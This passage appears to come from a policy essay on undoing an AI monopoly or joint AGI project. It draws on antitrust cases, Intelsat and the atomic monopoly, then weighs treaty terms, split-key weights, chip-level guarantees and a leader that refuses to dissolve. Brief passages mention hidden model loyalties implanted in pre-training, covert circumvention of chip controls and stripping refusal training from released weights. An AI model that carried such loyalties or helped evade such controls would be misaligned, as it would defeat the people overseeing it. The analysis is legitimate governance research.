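Companies can patent more without inventing more, but research spending in the industry also rose and average patent quality held up. A bigger limitation is that this is only one case. In ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), Watzinger and Schnitzer themselves warn that evidence on break-ups is scarce and the costs can be enormous. Splitting up a captured AI project would end its monopoly, but it could also spur innovation and restart the race, which is a drawback for anyone who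 wants AI to slow down.

Most of AT&T's pieces later merged again. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced the decree and let the regional companies offer long-distance service once they had opened their local networks to competitors. One of them, SBC, bought two others in the late 1990s. In 2005 SBC bought AT&T and took its name, and the next year it bought a third regional company. By the end of 2006 the original eight companies had become three.

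This did not restore the old monopoly. In 1996 AT&T had spun off its equipment business, which now belongs to Nokia. Mobile and cable companies had also begun to compete for local calls. The break-up lasted long enough for other suppliers to establish themselves.

### Standard Oil, IBM and Microsoft

Standard Oil refined around 90% of American oil at its peak and used its control of transport to shut out other refiners and drillers. After the Supreme Court upheld its break-up in 1911, shareholders received stock in all the successor companies, so the same people, above all John D. Rockefeller, owned companies that were supposed to compete. Even so, Watzinger and Schnitzer find that oil patents rose by 14.9% relative to comparable technologies (95% interval 5.3% to 24.6%).

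Newer companies such as Gulf and Texaco had already cut Standard's share to about two-thirds before the ruling, so the court was breaking up a company that already faced competition. Standard's successor companies stayed separate for longer than AT&T's. Exxon and Mobil, two of the largest, merged only in 1999, and BP had bought three others by 2000. Common ownership could be a problem in AI too. If a merged developer were broken up and its investors received shares in every resulting company, they would gain little when one company took business from another.

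The antitrust suit against IBM shows that a case can outlast the problem it was meant to fix. IBM had about 70% of the American mainframe market when the government sued in January 1969. The trial started in 1975 and was still under way on 8 January 1982, when the Justice Department dropped the case as without merit, on the same day that it settled with AT&T. By then, smaller computers were already eroding IBM's position. No court ordered a remedy, but IBM began pricing its software separately in 1969, which helped independent software companies. Historians disagree about how much the lawsuit influenced that decision.

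Windows ran on about 95% of PCs with Intel-compatible chips in the late 1990s. Developers wrote programs for Windows because it had the most users, and those programs attracted more users. The government sued in May 1998 over Microsoft's attempts to protect this position from the Netscape browser. In June 2000 the trial judge ordered Microsoft to split into an operating-system company and an applications company.

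A year later the appeals court upheld the main finding of illegal conduct but threw out the order to break up the company, because the judge had not held a hearing on the remedy and had secretly given interviews to reporters. The Bush administration then stopped seeking a break-up. Under a settlement that took effect in 2002, Microsoft had to share technical information with competitors and stop retaliating against PC makers that promoted rival software. Some people think the case kept Microsoft from crushing the young Google, but nobody can test that.

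### Google in 2026

Two courts have found that Google holds illegal monopolies, one in search and the other in advertising technology, but neither has ordered it to sell anything. Google paid phone makers and browser companies tens of billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default, according to the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, ruling in the search case, refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He ordered it to share data with competitors and supply them with search results, and extended part of the order to generative AI products.

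Both sides have appealed. Google wants the court to throw out the whole judgment, including its six years of remedies (PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*). The Justice Department wants a ban on payments for default placement but is no longer pursuing the sale of Chrome. The two sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), so a decision is unlikely before 2027. They were still arguing in the trial court in October about what the existing order requires (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

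In the advertising case, Google had illegally tied its ad exchange, where websites auction ad space, to the software that publishers use to sell that space. The Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell the exchange, but on 2 September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to order the sale. According to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), she thought a sale would be too complex, the government had not secured a buyer, and AI might disrupt the market anyway. Interested companies had testified, but they would not commit to buying a business they hadn't yet examined.

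The exchange technology is complex and handles 55 million requests per second by Google's estimate, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). But the plaintiffs had evidence that Google repeatedly found new ways to favour itself whenever it gave up an old one. Such behaviour is the usual argument for choosing divestiture over conduct rules.

Google must now connect its ad exchange and publisher software to competing products, and its main ad-buying tool must not favour that exchange. These rules last six years instead of the 15 the government wanted. The Department of Justice (2026) called the outcome "substantial relief" and was still considering its options in mid-September. Google is appealing, while publishers pursue their own claims for damages in New York, as Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* describes. Europe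 could still force a sale, since the European Commission has said that only divestment would fix the same conduct, according to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026).

American enforcers have now failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up a big technology company, as Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* points out. In one of these cases, the Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in November 2025 because the judge found that Meta had no monopoly.

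### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

Courts could divide Standard Oil and AT&T fairly easily because much of the separation was already in place. Standard Oil was a holding company with separate subsidiaries, and each of AT&T's local Bell companies ran its own network. Microsoft was a single company, and the appeals judges doubted that it would be easy to split.

A merged AI developer would at first look more like Standard Oil, since each former lab would still have its own staff, code and models. After a few years of joint work, it would look more like Microsoft. Model weights are easier to divide than pipelines because a court could give every successor a full copy. Chips would be harder to divide because the developer might rent most of them from cloud companies that also build AI.

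Other companies also have to be ready to compete once the monopoly ends. MCI, a long-distance company, had won an antitrust suit against AT&T by 1980, and equipment makers entered quickly after 1984. After a merger of the five leading AI developers, other companies would probably still have most of the world's AI chips, so they could hire engineers and start training models if the law allowed it. But if the merged project had been exclusive, they would have had no lawful way to gain recent experience at the frontier, and a judge could reasonably ask who would buy the parts of a broken-up project.

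The government's dependence on an AI monopolist would be the biggest obstacle to acting against it. The Defense Department sided with AT&T in both antitrust cases. It won in 1956 but lost in 1982, largely because William Baxter, the Justice Department's antitrust chief, refused to give in. An administration that relied on one AI developer for intelligence, cyberdefence and weapons would have a much stronger reason to protect it than the Pentagon had to protect a telephone company. Officials could replace Anthropic when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but they would have no substitute for a monopolist during a long lawsuit.

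Federal antitrust prosecutors work for the president, who can end a case. State attorneys general offer some protection against this. Several states kept fighting Microsoft after the federal government settled, but the last of them, Massachusetts, lost its appeal in 2004.

An independent court is the condition most likely to hold for a private AI company. Judge Greene kept the case against AT&T going while parts of the administration wanted it settled, and judges ruled against Google under two presidents. But a court can only apply existing law, and a developer that won through recursive self-improvement, without shutting out competitors, might have a lawful monopoly. A monopoly that Congress had created by statute would raise different problems, because the government would have to undo something it had set up itself.

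### Years in court

The quickest case in the table, over Google's advertising tools, took three years and seven months to reach a remedy, and appeals could add another year or more. The government sued in January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, and Judge Brinkema ruled shortly before the heads of AI labs called for a slowdown. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, and at that rate it would grow about fiftyfold in the time the case took.

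Courts can go faster. Microsoft's trial judge ordered a break-up 25 months after the suit began, but he saved time partly by skipping the hearing on the remedy, and an appeals court overturned the order. A court could also restrict a company's conduct while considering the case. That might stop a developer from cutting off its competitors, but it would not restore the time they had already lost.

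Delay did little harm in IBM's case because new kinds of computer were weakening the monopoly anyway. Mehta and Brinkema both thought AI might weaken Google's position in the same way. Investors don't seem to agree, since Alphabet's share price rose 45% in the year after Mehta's decision, according to ABC News. An AI monopolist might be even harder to disrupt, because it would be the company most likely to invent the next major technology.

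In the earlier invented example, a well-governed exclusive project is worth +10, a captured one is worth −10, and the two are equally likely. Suppose the harm from capture builds up by 1 point a year for ten years. If a court could always dissolve a captured project within two years, starting the project would be worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 2 = 4. If it took nine years, as with AT&T, starting it would be worth only 0.5. The government also won a lasting break-up in only two of eight cases, counting Meta. With a one-in-four chance of a break-up after nine years, the expected loss if the project is captured is 9.75, and starting it is worth about 0.1.

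Blocking a merger in advance is much quicker. Under the Clayton Act, another antitrust law, the government can challenge a deal that may substantially lessen competition without proving that a monopoly already exists. Companies planning a large merger must usually notify the government and wait at least 30 days, and a court fight over a preliminary order typically takes months. The government could have challenged the Instagram deal in 2012 and the WhatsApp deal in 2014, but it let both through.

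## State and treaty monopolies later opened to others

Courts can break up a company, but they can do little about a monopoly created by law or treaty, so the governments that created it have to open it themselves. The closest precedent for a joint AI project is Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill modelled his plan. It faced almost no competition for its first 20 years, and the timetable in its founding treaty did little to bring about the competition that came later.

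### Intelsat's first terms

In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company, to build a world satellite network with other countries. The US could have built the network alone, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). But the government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it feared that AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving only rich countries.

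The interim agreements that set up Intelsat opened for signature on 20 August 1964. Each of the 19 founding members had a quota, which fixed its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes. The text, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives 61.0% to Comsat, which represented the US. Britain had 8.4%, and France and West Germany had 6.1% each. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% between them, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion to make room. The US share could therefore never fall below 0.83 × 61.0 = 50.6%. (Forethought puts the starting share at 60.1%, but that would have made the floor slightly less than half.)

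Most decisions needed only a simple majority, so the US could pass them alone as long as enough other members attended. For 14 kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite, budgets and large contracts, the supporters' votes had to exceed the largest member's by 12.5 points. The US then needed at least one European ally, because Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points together. If members were deadlocked for 60 days over some of the early choices, the margin fell to 8.5, so the support of those three was just enough. The other members could never outvote the US. The US would be in much the same position under MacAskill's plan, which gives it 52% of the votes.

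### The renegotiation

European governments accepted these terms because they couldn't launch communications satellites themselves. A US position paper of February 1964, in the U.S. State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, predicted that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the system's early years. It added that the Europeans might let Comsat manage the system only in return for assurances about how Intelsat would work later.

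They got those assurances. Intelsat's governing committee had to recommend permanent terms by 1 January 1969, and the US then had three months to convene a conference. Members would aim to have the new terms in force by 1 January 1970. But the interim terms would continue until replaced, so a member that preferred them could gain by stalling. Forethought says the US tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

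The conference met on time, in February 1969, but the permanent agreement took effect only on 12 February 1973, three years late. It capped the US vote at 40%, took management away from Comsat by 1979 and created an assembly in which each country had one vote.

The US could have prevented all this. The United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* required two-thirds of the members, holding two-thirds of the quotas, to join before it could take effect, and the US alone held more than half of them. The US probably agreed because it already had what it wanted most. Intelsat had chosen the kind of satellite the US preferred and had reached every continent by 1969. The US also needed other countries to build or allow ground stations, and any member could leave on three months' notice.

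The renegotiation gave the other members more control over the monopoly but did little to end it. The new agreement included a procedure for approving separate regional systems, but Intelsat was still the only wholesale supplier of some international satellite services in the early 1980s, according to *Telecommunications* (Hecker, 2005), testimony to Congress from its audit office.

### How Intelsat lost its monopoly

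For two decades the US helped protect Intelsat from rivals. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)*, Rostow (1967) told federal agencies they could refuse launches and satellite technology to countries that would use them to undermine the single global system. In the 1970s the US agreed to launch two Franco-German satellites, called Symphonie, only if they didn't compete commercially with Intelsat. This was one reason Europe developed its own rocket, Ariane.

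The US reversed its policy in 1984, when President Reagan determined that the national interest required satellite systems that competed with Intelsat. This allowed American customers to use them. By then satellites had become cheaper, and some companies that ran domestic networks wanted to sell international services. PanAmSat launched the first private rival satellite in 1988, on an Ariane rocket. In the 1990s fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's telephone business.

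The new satellite companies pressed for Intelsat's privatisation, complaining that it was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax. Many of its owners were state telephone companies, some of which also decided whether a rival could enter their country's market. Some of Intelsat's own members wanted privatisation too, because an organisation of governments made business decisions too slowly. With the Cold War over, the US had less reason to use satellites to win over developing countries. Intelsat announced in 1999 that it would become a private company.

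The U.S. Congress' *Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (2000), or ORBIT Act, followed that announcement and gave Intelsat until 1 April 2001 to privatise. If Intelsat privatised in a way that harmed competition, American regulators could restrict or revoke its permission to offer many services in the US. Until it privatised, the government would oppose its requests for new orbital positions. Intelsat transferred its business to a private company on 18 July 2001. Many of the companies and experts interviewed for Hecker's testimony thought the Act had done little or nothing to open foreign markets, which were already opening.

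Before privatisation, Intelsat had also spun off New Skies. Policymakers worried that a private Intelsat would use the size it had built up under the treaty to crush competitors, according to SpaceNews. The ORBIT Act therefore barred the two companies from merging for 11 years. The US had repealed the ban by July 2005, Satellite Today (2005) reported, only four years after privatisation.

### America's atomic monopoly

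The US government opened its domestic monopoly on atomic energy in stages. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country and every plant that could produce enough of it for a bomb. The Act also made data on weapons, the production of this material and its use for power secret, and anyone who disclosed them with intent to injure the US could face execution. But Congress expected to revise the law. Once a civilian use became practical, the Commission had to report on it to the president, and could license that use 90 days after the report reached Congress.

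Congress replaced the Act in 1954 and let private companies own reactors under licence. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes this mostly to fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would overtake the US in civilian nuclear power. Companies had also told Congress in 1953 that they couldn't make progress without access to more technical data. But they were slow to build reactors after the change, because reactors were expensive and unlikely to make money soon. By August 1955, only five companies or groups had announced plans to build one.

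US law still required the government to own nuclear fuel. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, President Johnson (1964) called this requirement "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". He signed the bill ending it on 26 August 1964, six days after the Intelsat agreements opened for signature.

Enrichment, which raises the proportion of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, took much longer to open to others. In the mid-1970s a group led by the engineering company Bechtel was preparing to build a private plant for nearly $3 billion, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*. But the government was still the only domestic supplier in 1986, although foreign suppliers had by then ended its monopoly in the non-communist world (Montange, 1986, *The Federal Uranium Enrichment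 Program*).

Montange puts much of the blame on the US government. In 1974 it stopped taking new enrichment orders, which pushed foreign governments to develop their own plants. It also overestimated future demand about tenfold. By 1985 the non-communist world had nearly twice the enrichment capacity it needed. The European consortium Urenco could enrich uranium for an estimated $90 a unit, while the American price was as high as $135.

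In 1990 Congress began to consider selling the government's uranium enrichment business because it feared that American utilities were turning to foreign suppliers. A bank's estimate that the sale could raise more than $5 billion did much to advance the idea, according to Government Executive (1997), and the banker who presented that estimate later ran the company. The government moved the business into a state-owned corporation in 1993 and sold the shares in July 1998.

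| Year | What the government released | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Reactors and much technical data | Fuel, enrichment and safety licensing |
| 1964 | Ownership of fuel | Enrichment, and control over who could hold fuel |
| 1998 | The enrichment business | Oversight of the private company on national security grounds |
| Never | | Weapons, and secrecy about their design |

A committee that President Clinton set up two months before the sale provided the oversight, according to the U.S. Code (2014). The private company also remained the government's agent for buying uranium from dismantled Russian weapons, according to GAO. About three years after the Fukushima accident of 2011, the company was preparing for bankruptcy while Urenco was doubling the size of its plant in New Mexico, according to a report summarised in SEJ's *Company Struggles to Keep U.S. in the Uranium Enrichment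 Game*.

### The part that stayed closed

The Soviet Union ended America's world monopoly on nuclear weapons when it tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, three years after the first Atomic Energy Act, but the U.S. government has kept its domestic monopoly for 80 years. The current text of the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (2024) includes amendments from July 2024, and private companies still can't make nuclear weapons on their own account.

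The US government kept control of nuclear weapons even though foreign competition was at least as threatening there as in nuclear power. Bombs had no civilian customers, and each new nuclear rival gave the government another reason to keep control. A frontier AI model can serve civilian customers and also help with an attack. A government might therefore open an AI monopoly only as far as the United States opened its atomic monopoly in 1954. Companies could run and adapt models, but only the state could train the most capable ones.

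### What could open an AI monopoly

| Cause of opening | Where it mattered | Could it arise if an AI project banned outside development? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside competitors | Reactors, enrichment, Intelsat from 1984 | Only beyond the reach of the ban, or through work it permits |
| Commercial demand | Reactors, nuclear fuel, Intelsat from 1984 | Yes, but it may be satisfied by access to the project's models |
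| A change in the founding state's interest | Reactors, Intelsat from 1984 | Yes, if the state stops benefiting from the monopoly |
| A date in the agreement | Intelsat's renegotiation | Yes, if other members can insist on it |

An exclusive American project would still have foreign competitors, as the atomic monopoly did, but an international project that covered every capable country would have none. Competition would also depend on the scope of the ban. Some of the pressure to open Intelsat's market came from companies that had learned the business on domestic satellites, which the treaty allowed. Companies could gain similar experience under MacAskill's narrow ban, but far fewer could under MAGIC's much lower compute limit. Better algorithms that stayed under the limit could also provide some competition, much as cables competed with satellites.

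Refusing to supply others can create competitors. American restrictions on launches encouraged Europe to build Ariane, and America's closed order books for uranium enrichment encouraged other countries to build their own plants. An AI project that withheld its best models might similarly encourage other countries to develop their own. But a project backed by controls on chips might be able to stop its rivals, whereas the US could not stop Europe from building rockets.

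The founding state's interest may be harder to change in AI. In 1964 the US expected its lead in satellites to shrink, so it was willing to give up later influence in return for control over early decisions. Forethought notes that the US may be less willing to make that trade if it expects its dominance in AI to grow. It could expect this if an AI project were improving itself quickly.

Of the four causes, only a date set in the agreement does not depend on outside change. The date in Intelsat's agreement worked, though slowly, and the other members had some leverage when it arrived. Members of an AI project could have less leverage if the ban had closed their own labs and the project no longer needed their chips or staff.

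### Allowing for the choice of cases

This comparison includes satellites, reactors and enrichment because governments opened them, so they can't be used to estimate how often monopolies open. All three had outside competitors, but that is weak evidence that competition led governments to open them. If 80% of state monopolies have outside competitors, whether or not they open, three chosen at random would all have them about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). The weapons case also shows that outside competitors aren't enough to open a monopoly.

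Comparing the parts of the atomic monopoly avoids some of this problem, because all began under the same government and the same law. The parts with civilian customers opened, but weapons did not. That fits the idea that commercial demand matters. However, weapons are also far more dangerous than reactor fuel, and one country's history isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

The evidence on speed is stronger, because these cases exclude monopolies that never opened and so make opening look faster than it usually is. Even so, private reactors took 8 years, private fuel 18, approval of competitors to Intelsat 20, and private enrichment 52.

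## Terms that would let a joint project be undone

The members of a joint AI project could agree that it must end on a certain date, that any member may leave, or that several governments will hold the model weights. These terms are easy to accept at the start, when the project still needs its members' money and chips, but they matter most later, when the project may be strong enough to ignore them.

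### Why promises weaken as a project grows

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the US could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This is difficult because a penalty for breaking such a promise may look large today but be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, and because the people who made the promise may leave office or change their minds. MacAskill's interim treaty could last until five years after AGI, and those five years would include at least one US presidential election.

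Spending money up front to show good faith doesn't help much, because a government that secretly planned to dominate others would spend it too. A good reputation matters only to a state that still needs others' cooperation. *Law-Following AI 3* notes that Ukraine gave up its Soviet nuclear weapons in return for security assurances that Russia later violated. By then, Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to fall back on.

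Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model an agreement between two blocs that would otherwise race. Suppose each bloc values winning the race at 1.5 times the existing balance of power, and the first to break the agreement has a 75% chance of winning. They calculate that a 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both blocs in. In a simplified version, the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. If c is the chance of catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worth

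0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − c),

which is less than 1 when c is above 11%. If the leader's chance of winning has risen to 99%, c has to be above 33%. So a leader can have good reason to sign an agreement and good reason to break it a few years later.

Patell and Guest point out that a commitment may need to last only until other countries catch up. A project that is ahead but still buys foreign chips has more reason to keep its promises than a self-sufficient one.

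### Who could enforce each term

The table assumes that the project already has the strongest AI and that its leading member wants to keep control.

| Term | Who could enforce it then | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Other members | Nothing, unless the chips or weights need their consent to work |
| Compulsory renegotiation | Other members | Anything the leader still needs from them |
| Right to leave | The member that leaves | Its own staff and chips, and any weights it may take |
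| Weights locked with several keys | Enough of the keyholders | Refusal to unlock stored copies |
| Full copies of the weights | Each holder | The model itself, if the holder has chips to run it |
| Data centres in several countries | Host governments | Police or troops at the site |
| Published capability reports | Legislators, voters and other members | Budgets, elections and sanctions |
| Courts and inspectors | Officials of the leading member | Police, who would have to act against their own government |
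| Limits on selling, owning and lobbying | Prosecutors and banks | Fines and frozen accounts |
| A deposit that the leader forfeits if it cheats | Whoever holds the deposit | The deposit, which may be small compared with the gains from cheating |

### Dates and exits

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) warns that an expiry date may lead parties to race to be strongest by the renegotiation, when the stronger party will get better terms. In its example, if either the US or China wins outright, the winner controls 10,000 units of resources and the loser controls 1. Each cares about the order of magnitude it ends up with, so at even odds it would accept any guaranteed share above 100 units. But if one side's chance of winning rises to 99%, that side will want at least 9,120 units, which leaves at most 880 for the other.

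The weaker members would therefore do better to settle the terms of dissolution at the start. Settling them early conflicts with the main reason for an interim treaty, which is that people will understand AI better later. One compromise would be to fix the minimum each member keeps after dissolution, such as a copy of the weights, a share of the chips and the right to train its own models, and decide the rest later.

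Forethought also cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable the continent's resources would be. The treaty is still in force, but none of its members could have used those 30 years to become too powerful for the others to challenge.

What starts the countdown also matters. Under MacAskill's draft, published by Forethought, an expert committee would, if necessary, decide when AGI had arrived, so a leader that wanted more time could dispute the committee's finding until the backstop date of 2045. An earlier trigger, such as AI doing most of the project's research, would leave the other members in a better position, but they would need honest capability reports to know when the project had reached it. Patell and Guest explain that the members would have to check known models and make sure no secret ones existed, which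 might mean tracking large amounts of compute across a whole country.

Unlike Intelsat's interim terms, an AI treaty could end the project's authority automatically on the expiry date. Refusing to dissolve would then be plainly illegal, but the data centres could keep running.

MacAskill's draft has no withdrawal clause. Even if it had one, a country that left and trained a model above the draft's compute limit would lose its good standing and be cut out of AI-related trade. A useful exit clause would lift the limit for the departing member and let it take chips and model weights with it. But the US could use the same clause, and with half the project's chips on its soil, it would gain the most by leaving. North Korea set a precedent for leaving a treaty and then building the weapon it banned. It expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation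 Treaty the next month and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Courts, inspectors and business limits

A court can declare that the leader has broken the treaty, but it cannot enforce its ruling. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the US owed Nicaragua reparations for supporting attacks on it. The US rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Inspectors cannot enforce the treaty either, but they can warn others before the leader expels them.

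Hadshar and Davidson's Forethought note suggests limiting a single project's right to make money, advertise, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. These limits are more promising because they apply from the start, while prosecutors are still stronger than the project. A project that owned no newspapers and had made no campaign donations would have fewer political allies when it asked for more time. But the limits would do little to restrain a president who already controlled the government running the project.

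### Weights and chips in several hands

One way to share the weights is MacAskill's split key, under which six of the nine founding members must agree to unlock a stored copy. Together, the other eight can stop the US from using a stored copy, and any six of them could unlock one without the US if they had the encrypted file. But the US, as leader, could get round the scheme by never encrypting its newest model.

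Alternatively, each member could have a full copy of the model. Belfield suggests his allied partnership could transfer trained weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, or let users reach the model over the internet. The project could cut off online access at any time, but it couldn't easily take back a copy.

Aarne and Petrie describe a technology that could combine these features. A tamper-resistant processor on each AI chip would check what the chip was doing and, in some versions, enforce agreed rules. Members could then run a shared model privately on their own chips. They could not extract its weights, and nobody could withdraw the model. The chips could also require a signed licence to operate.

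The effect of an expiry date depends on how many members must sign to renew the licences. If any one member's signature is enough, the US, as leader, can license its own chips. If all nine must sign, New Zealand could shut the project down alone by refusing. Under a six-of-nine rule, the US would need five partners to renew, so the expiry date would constrain it.

No member could rewrite such rules alone. A country that could make its own unrestricted chips could still leave gradually, but the others would have time to react. Aarne and Petrie worry more that one member might secretly find a way around the restrictions and then refuse to sign any change that would free the others, which would leave it the only country not bound by the rules. Patell and Guest report that the technology may take several years to develop.

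More speculatively, Forethought raises the possibility that the US and China could jointly build a neutral military force, run by AI systems designed to uphold the treaty. In the past, such a force would have been an irresistible target for capture, but Forethought thinks AI controllers could in principle be tamper-proof. That would require much better methods of making AI follow fixed rules than anyone has now. Patell and Guest note that each system would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same rules. This could preserve bad rules as effectively as good ones.

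### A project that only does pre-training

Tom Davidson has suggested limiting the project's work so that it never becomes so powerful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two stages of building a model. In pre-training, developers feed the model huge amounts of data to give it broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine it, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

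Under Davidson's plan, only the central project could increase the compute used in pre-training. It would also test its models for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, turn them into products and compete to sell them.

| Power | Who would hold it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the data and design for pre-training | Project |
| Deciding whether a model is safe to release | Project |
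| Using the newest model first | Project |
| Making AI agents that do AI research | Project |
| Adapting models and building products | Companies |
| Setting prices and keeping the profits | Companies |
| Advertising and political lobbying | Companies |

The project could not charge monopoly prices or spend its profits on politics. The companies would have money, skilled staff and a strong reason to complain if the project treated them unfairly. But someone would still have to ensure that they all had equal access, and *AI centralization and the One Ring* identifies this as a remaining single point of control. During pre-training, the project might also be able to give a model a hidden loyalty that survived the companies' changes.

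The largest gap is Davidson's exception for the project's own work. The project could do any post-training it needed for pre-training and safety tests, including making agents for AI research. Those agents could drive recursive self-improvement, so a project that had them could get far ahead of everyone without selling anything. Giving the companies the same agents would reduce this advantage but also let them race.

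The restriction could also lose its meaning if post-training became more important. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning took 17% of the compute used to develop one family of models, excluding some data generation, and predicts that the share will grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% in a model with 50 million parameters (weights) to 28% in one with 680 million. At the same rate of increase, it would be about half for a model with 680 billion parameters, but that model is a thousand times larger than any in the data, so this is only weak evidence.

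If half the compute did go to post-training, most of the competition would move there, and the companies could race each other and skimp on safety much as labs might today. The same study found that better pre-trained models reached higher ceilings after reinforcement learning, so pre-training would still limit what the companies could achieve, and the project would keep some control.

A law would therefore have to limit all the compute that companies add, because a company could otherwise continue pre-training under another name. At a 28% share of total training compute, reinforcement learning uses 39% as much compute as the earlier training (0.28/0.72). A cap of 20% of the earlier compute would allow about half of that, so companies would probably lobby to raise it.

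Davidson's project would be easier to undo than a full monopoly if the companies held the weights on their own hardware. They would still have the latest released model and most of the skills needed to carry on, though not recent experience of large pre-training runs. If they had to adapt the models on the project's servers, the project could cut them all off at once. But distributing the weights creates a safety risk, because anyone who holds them can cheaply undo much of the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

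### If the leader refuses to dissolve the project

Suppose MacAskill's nine-country project has the strongest AI in the world when it reaches its expiry date. Eight of the founding countries want to dissolve it, but the US refuses.

**If they have full copies of the weights but few chips,** they can each run the current model on whatever hardware they have or can borrow from another member. They can use it to defend their computer networks, keep their economies supplied with AI and check American claims about what the model can do. But they will soon fall behind. If the US has ten times their compute and research speed is proportional to compute, the US will do a year of their work in about five weeks.

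**If the compute is divided but the weights are not,** the eight can seize or switch off the half of the project's chips on their soil. If that half is split equally, each has about 6% of the total, so they need to act together. The US could raise its side's share to 62.5% by offering two of them a better deal. The eight might find a usable copy of the model running in their data centres, but a careful leader would have moved its best work home before the expiry date. In that case the eight would have to train a replacement.

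With both weights and compute, the eight could set up a real competitor within days. This is the only arrangement that leaves them close to equal with the US, and it would also restart the race the project was meant to end.

**If they have neither,** they can only withhold other things that the US needs. The last column is a rough judgement.

| Member | What it could withhold | Effect on American AI |
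|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's chipmaking machines and the engineers who service them | Large, but only on new chips |
| Germany | Optics and lasers for those machines | Large but slow |
| Japan | Chemicals and equipment for chip factories | Large, once stocks run out |
| South Korea | Fast memory for AI chips | Large, but only on new chips |
| Canada | Electricity and uranium | Some, mostly local |
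| Britain | Intelligence and military cooperation | Little |
| Australia | Access to shared intelligence bases | Little |
| New Zealand | Intelligence cooperation | Almost none |

Forethought thinks that other countries could gain access to the model weights by threatening war or threatening to cut off chipmaking components. But chips that the US has already installed would keep working after a cutoff. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, so at that pace a year without new chips would leave the US with a third of the compute it would otherwise have had. That would be a serious loss for a project still years from superintelligence, but the threat would have little force if the project were only weeks away. The US could also retaliate, for example against Britain, whose nuclear missiles come from a pool shared with the US Navy.

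The members could rehearse their safeguards to find out much earlier whether they work. Once a year, the host governments could switch off their data centres for a day, and each member could start the model from its own copy. If a leader refused to take part in the second year, the others would learn its intentions while they could still stop sending money and chips.
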